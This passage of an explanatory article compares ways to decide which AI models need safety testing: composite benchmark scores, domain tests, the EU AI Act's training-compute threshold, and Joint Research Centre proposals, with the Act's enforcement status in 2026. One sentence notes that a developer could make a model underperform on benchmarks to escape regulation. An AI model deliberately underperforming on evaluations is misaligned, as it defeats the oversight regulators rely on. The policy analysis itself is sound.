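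Suppose also that each false alarm causes a loss of 30 units through delays and unnecessary restrictions, and let M be the loss from releasing a dangerous model without safeguards.

| Rule | Testing cost | Dangerous models missed | False alarms | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Composite only | 20 | 1 | 5 | 170 + M |
| Two-stage | 100 | 1 | 1 | 130 + M |
| Domain test for every model | 200 | 0 | 2 | 260 |

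If a miss costs 50 units, the two-stage rule has the lowest total cost, at 180 units. If a miss costs 1,000 units, the two-stage rule costs 1,130, while testing every model still costs 260. The two approaches cost the same when a miss costs 130 units, as much as only 13 domain tests. A miss that led to a severe cyberattack would surely cost much more than that.

The composite alone never has the lowest total loss in this table, because it creates too many false alarms. If a false alarm counted as a loss of 10 units instead of 30, the total loss would be 70 + M for the composite, 110 + M for the two-stage rule and 220 for the domain test. The composite would then have the lowest total as long as M, the loss from a miss, was below 150 units. The choice between the composite and the two-stage rule therefore depends on the loss assigned to a false alarm, while M determines whether either rule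 beats the domain test.

The two-stage rule misses the same dangerous model as the composite because the company never gives that model the domain test, so a better domain test would not help. The company could instead lower the composite score at which it starts domain testing. If it tested 12 models instead of 8, and the missed one was among them, it would find all 4 dangerous models and testing would cost 140 units. Even with both of the domain test's false alarms, the total cost would be 200 units, less than the 260 for testing every model.

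But the company can't know in advance how far to lower the trigger, because a model that is unusually specialised in hacking may have a composite score well below those of safer models. Four dangerous models are also too few to measure how often a test misses one. A test that catches 3 of the 4 could have a true detection rate anywhere from about 19% to 99%, and one that catches all 4 could still have a rate as low as 40%.

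The harm from missing a dangerous capability also depends on whether the company can correct the mistake. A company that runs a model on its own computers can add safeguards or withdraw access when it discovers the danger, but it can't recall an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. The company therefore has more reason to run the domain test for an open-weight release, whatever the composite score. It also has good reason to run the test for any model it has trained heavily on finding and exploiting software flaws.

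## European Union law: when a model counts as a systemic risk

Anthropic and OpenAI can change their own thresholds, but the European Union's AI Act sets one in law for every developer that puts a model on the EU market. The Act relies first on the amount of computation used to train the model, which is a cruder measure than any composite score. Developers of the models selected this way must then run domain tests to check for particular dangers.

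### How the Act sorts models

The Act defines a general-purpose model as one that shows significant generality, can competently do a wide range of distinct tasks, and can become part of many other products. Its developer must document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content.

Some general-purpose models also count as posing systemic risk. Their developers must evaluate them, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from cyberattack. The European Commission's *Article 51* page gives two ways for a model to qualify. One is to have "high-impact capabilities", which *Recital 111* of the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Regulators presume that a model has them if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP), or single arithmetic steps.

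The Commission, the EU's executive, can also classify a model as a systemic risk by deciding that it has equivalent capabilities or impact. It can act on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. *Annex XIII* lists the criteria, which include the number of parameters, the training data, the computation used, the types of input and output, benchmark results, and how widely people use the model.

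A developer whose model is above the threshold can contest the presumption with evidence about the model's capabilities, according to the law blog Technology's Legal Edge. The amount of computation therefore sets a default classification, which evidence about capabilities can overturn in either direction.

### What training compute misses

For most language models, a simple formula gives the approximate training compute:

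training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens of training text

Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens (words or parts of words). These figures give a training compute of 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, nearly four times the threshold.

Compute resembles a composite score because it puts every model on one general scale, but it measures what went into the model instead of what the model can do. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025) reports that compute correlates weakly with performance across many tasks and does not reliably predict performance on a single task. A regulator therefore learns little about a model's hacking skill from its compute alone. Kearns's Oxford study gives another reason to doubt compute as a predictor, because model size, one of the two factors in the formula, predicted scores on hidden benchmarks much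 less accurately than other test scores did.

Additional training that uses little compute is one source of error. Erben and colleagues cite a 1.3-billion-parameter model whose accuracy on school mathematics problems rose from 45% to 68% after further training that used about 2% of the original compute. If a developer improved a model's hacking skill in the same way, its total training compute would hardly change. That total also leaves out the computation a model uses when it reasons at length before answering. As training methods improve, a model below the threshold can match one that needed far more compute a few years earlier.

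### Scoring generality in four domains

The study by Erben and colleagues is one of six that outside experts wrote for the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service. Another, *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation* (Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025), proposes a way to decide whether a model is general-purpose, but does not address whether the model poses a systemic risk.

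Burden and colleagues chose four domains from a list of 14 cognitive abilities: attention and search; comprehension and expression; conceptualisation, learning and abstraction; and quantitative and logical reasoning. They measure each with ADeLe, which scores a model by how demanding a task it can complete half the time.

They want to calibrate ADeLe's levels against people, but checking level 5 directly would require testing about 100,000 people for one expected success. They suggest extrapolating from easier tasks instead, so the scale would be least certain for the strongest models.

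The four scores then have to produce one verdict. In an invented case, a model scores 90, 90, 90 and 30 out of 100. The arithmetic mean adds the scores and divides by four:

(90 + 90 + 90 + 30) / 4 = 75

The geometric mean multiplies them and takes the fourth root:

(90 × 90 × 90 × 30)^(1/4) ≈ 68

The harmonic mean divides four by the sum of the reciprocals:

4 / (1/90 + 1/90 + 1/90 + 1/30) = 60

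The table compares this model with one that scores 70 in every domain.

| Rule | Uneven model (90, 90, 90, 30) | Even model (70, 70, 70, 70) |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 75 | 70 |
| Geometric mean | 68 | 70 |
| Harmonic mean | 60 | 70 |
| At least 50 in every domain | Fails | Passes |
| At least 50 in three of the four domains | Passes | Passes |

If the law required a mean of 70, the uneven model would qualify only under the arithmetic mean. It would not qualify under a rule requiring 50 in every domain, although it scores higher than the even model in three of the four.

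### How much the rule matters for real models

Burden and colleagues compared the three means on the 15 models from the main ADeLe study. Most models had fairly even profiles, so their means were close together. GPT-4o's, for example, were 3.90, 3.87 and 3.84. The threshold mattered much more than the choice of mean, as a count based on the study's scores shows.

| Threshold | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean |
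|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 8 models qualify | 8 | 8 |
| 3.5 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 4.0 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 4.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The researchers therefore consider the arithmetic mean reasonable because it is the simplest. That conclusion depends on the models tested, since a more specialised model's means could differ as much as those in the invented case.

They describe 4.0 as a sensible threshold that would include GPT-4o, but GPT-4o scores 3.90 in their own table. A much smaller DeepSeek model, with 14 billion parameters, scores 4.13 and would be included. Llama 3.1 405B scores 3.73, so it would not count as general-purpose at this threshold, even though its training compute creates a presumption of systemic risk.

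Rules that set a pass mark for each domain are more sensitive. When Burden and colleagues required every ability to reach the threshold, the number of qualifying models fell quickly as the threshold rose. Changing the required number of abilities by one could change whether several models qualified. They suggest requiring a pass in three of four domains as one possible rule, because even the best models have occasional weak spots.

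A rule designed to measure generality can miss dangerous models. Suppose a model scores 30 in three domains and 90 in hacking. Its arithmetic mean is 45, its geometric mean about 39 and its harmonic mean 36, so the means that penalise unevenness more give this model lower scores. A regulator worried about cyberattacks would do better with a rule that treats a high score in any one dangerous domain as enough to classify a model as a systemic risk. The harmonic mean makes more sense when a harm requires several skills at once and a model's weakest skill limits what an attacker can do with it.

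### A composite score for high-impact capabilities

A third study does address high-impact capabilities. Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025), in *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*, would replace or supplement compute with a composite of benchmark results. They ran 33 models on MMLU-Pro (exam questions), GPQA Diamond (hard science questions), the hardest level of the MATH benchmark, and HumanEval (short programming problems). The first principal component accounted for 69% of the variance, and they used it as the measure of general capability:

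score = 2.60 × MMLU-Pro + 3.27 × GPQA Diamond + 2.30 × MATH + 1.98 × HumanEval − 5.25

GPT-4o's benchmark results, each on a scale from 0 to 1, were 0.735, 0.439, 0.476 and 0.902. These give a composite score of about 0.98, or 0.99 with unrounded weights. Hobbhahn and colleagues used GPT-4o's score as an illustrative threshold, and nine of the 33 models reached it. Llama 3.1 405B scored only 0.52, although it exceeds the compute threshold. The composite is probably the better guide to its relative capability, because it uses the model's actual results.

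However, a model's legal status could depend on a very small difference. Mistral Large scored 0.94, and another 1.6 percentage points on GPQA Diamond would have put it above GPT-4o.

Faulty testing can cause much larger errors. DeepSeek-R1, a strong reasoning model, came third from last because it kept running out of tokens before submitting an answer. The researchers acknowledge this and describe the exercise as a proof of concept. The data probably contain other errors, since Llama 2 7B, a weak model from 2023, scored 73% on the mathematics problems, compared with 48% for GPT-4o.

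Hobbhahn and colleagues consider the ranking robust because removing any one benchmark left about 96% of pairs of models in the same order. But many of those pairs consist of a strong model and a very weak one, so the test is weaker evidence about models near the threshold, where a change of order would matter legally. The study also did not compare scores with any harm.

To save money, they propose testing in stages. A model that scores below 65% on MMLU-Pro would need no further tests. The others would take the science and mathematics tests, with illustrative minimums of 40% and 45%. Only models that passed those would take the rest, including more expensive tests of programming agents.

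They also recommend updating the benchmarks and threshold every six months. A perfect result on all four benchmarks gives a score of only 4.90, and o3-mini had already reached 3.11 in early 2025, so the formula would soon stop separating the best models. Regular updates would fix this, but a developer planning a long training run could not be sure which threshold would apply when it ended.

### From a capability score to safety tests

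*The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (Vanschoren, 2025) proposes a dual trigger, in which regulators would consider both a model's general capabilities and its tendency towards particular harms, because capability alone does not determine risk.

Since safety tests are expensive, he would apply them in two tiers. The first would cover every general-purpose model, using cheap capability benchmarks and quick tests for harmful manipulation and loss of human control. A model would move to the second tier if it exceeded the capability threshold, raised a warning in the quick tests, or was meant for a high-risk use such as medical diagnosis. The second tier would test more thoroughly for risks such as cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

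This is safer than the two-stage rule based on a composite alone, because a model with a modest general score can still reach the second tier in other ways. But the quick tests do not cover hacking or biology. A specialised hacking model sold as an ordinary programming assistant could have a low general score, raise no warning and skip the tests designed to find its main danger. Adding a short test for each domain to the first tier would reduce this problem, but would require more testing.

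The sixth study proposes using a model's reach, the number of people who use it, as an indicator of systemic risk, according to CADE's *EU researchers propose reach as a new measure of systemic risk*. Neither composite nor domain scores measure reach, yet a biased model with 100 million users could do more harm than a more capable one with 1,000.

### Why a law may prefer a worse predictor

In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) defend using compute to choose which models deserve closer scrutiny. For that purpose, a regulator may accept a less accurate predictor if it has practical advantages.

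Compute is an easy measure for a small regulator to use because developers have to plan and pay for it anyway. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reports that the unit responsible for evaluating models had 36 staff just before the Commission's new powers took effect. A team that size could not run a full set of cyber and biology tests on every general-purpose model.

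Training compute can also be estimated early. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that a model will cross it. Erben and colleagues think that developers usually learn this between one and three weeks before the main training run starts. Developers can run benchmarks only once a model exists, and some capabilities become clear only after release.

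Finally, compute is fairly hard to dispute, because outsiders can check a developer's estimate against the hardware it used. In the data that Erben and colleagues examined, estimates based on hardware and on the parameter formula differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. A difference of that size would not affect a model at five times the threshold, but it could decide a close case. If one method gave 0.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP and the other 1.26 × 10²⁵, only the second would exceed the threshold. Erben and colleagues propose taking the geometric mean, which here is 1.06 × 10²⁵, just over the threshold.

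Benchmark results are easier to contest than training compute because they depend on the prompts, tools and time allowed. *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, a submission in the German parliament's lobbying register, argues that benchmarks change too often and lack the standard methods needed for legal certainty. It supports using compute as the criterion for now, with capability tests as an optional alternative. A developer could also avoid regulation by making a model underperform on a benchmark without making it worse for customers, whereas cutting training compute to stay below the threshold would usually make it worse for them.

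Despite these advantages, the presumption can miss dangerous models. It does not cover a specialised model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP, however good that model is at hacking or designing viruses. The Commission can still designate the model if it qualifies as general-purpose, but only after someone notices the danger.

Erben and colleagues recommended raising the threshold tenfold, to 10²⁶ FLOP, because the current figure would also include many older models that probably pose no systemic risk. Llama 3.1 405B would then fall below the threshold, but so would any dangerous model trained with a similar amount of compute. The change would also help only briefly. Training compute for notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2018 and 2024, and at that pace it increases tenfold in about a year and a half.

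CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank, argues more broadly that these one-dimensional thresholds depart from the Act's original technologically neutral approach.

### What the Commission has adopted

The Act's duties for developers of general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026. The Commission can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026).

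As of late November 2026, the Commission was not known to have decided to change the compute threshold or replace it with a benchmark formula. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reported in February that an internal note listed a review of the threshold as a priority for the year and the criteria for systemic risk as a lower priority. In April, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that tens of models would probably exceed the threshold within months and that the Commission had not committed to changing it. The Digital Omnibus, which amended the Act in July, mainly delayed rules for high-risk AI systems, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). Those rules cover uses such as recruitment and medical devices and are separate from the rules on systemic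 risk.

Enforcement has begun with requests for information. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that the Commission's AI Office sent the first on 29 August. Some were about safety, security and outside testing, while others, sent to more than 30 companies, were about copyright and training data. Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reports that the Commission was reviewing the replies in October and notes that a request does not imply a breach.

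The Joint Research Centre studies have no legal force. The Joint Research Centre (2025) expects them to inform policy, but each study carries a notice that its recommendations are its authors' opinions, not the Commission's position.
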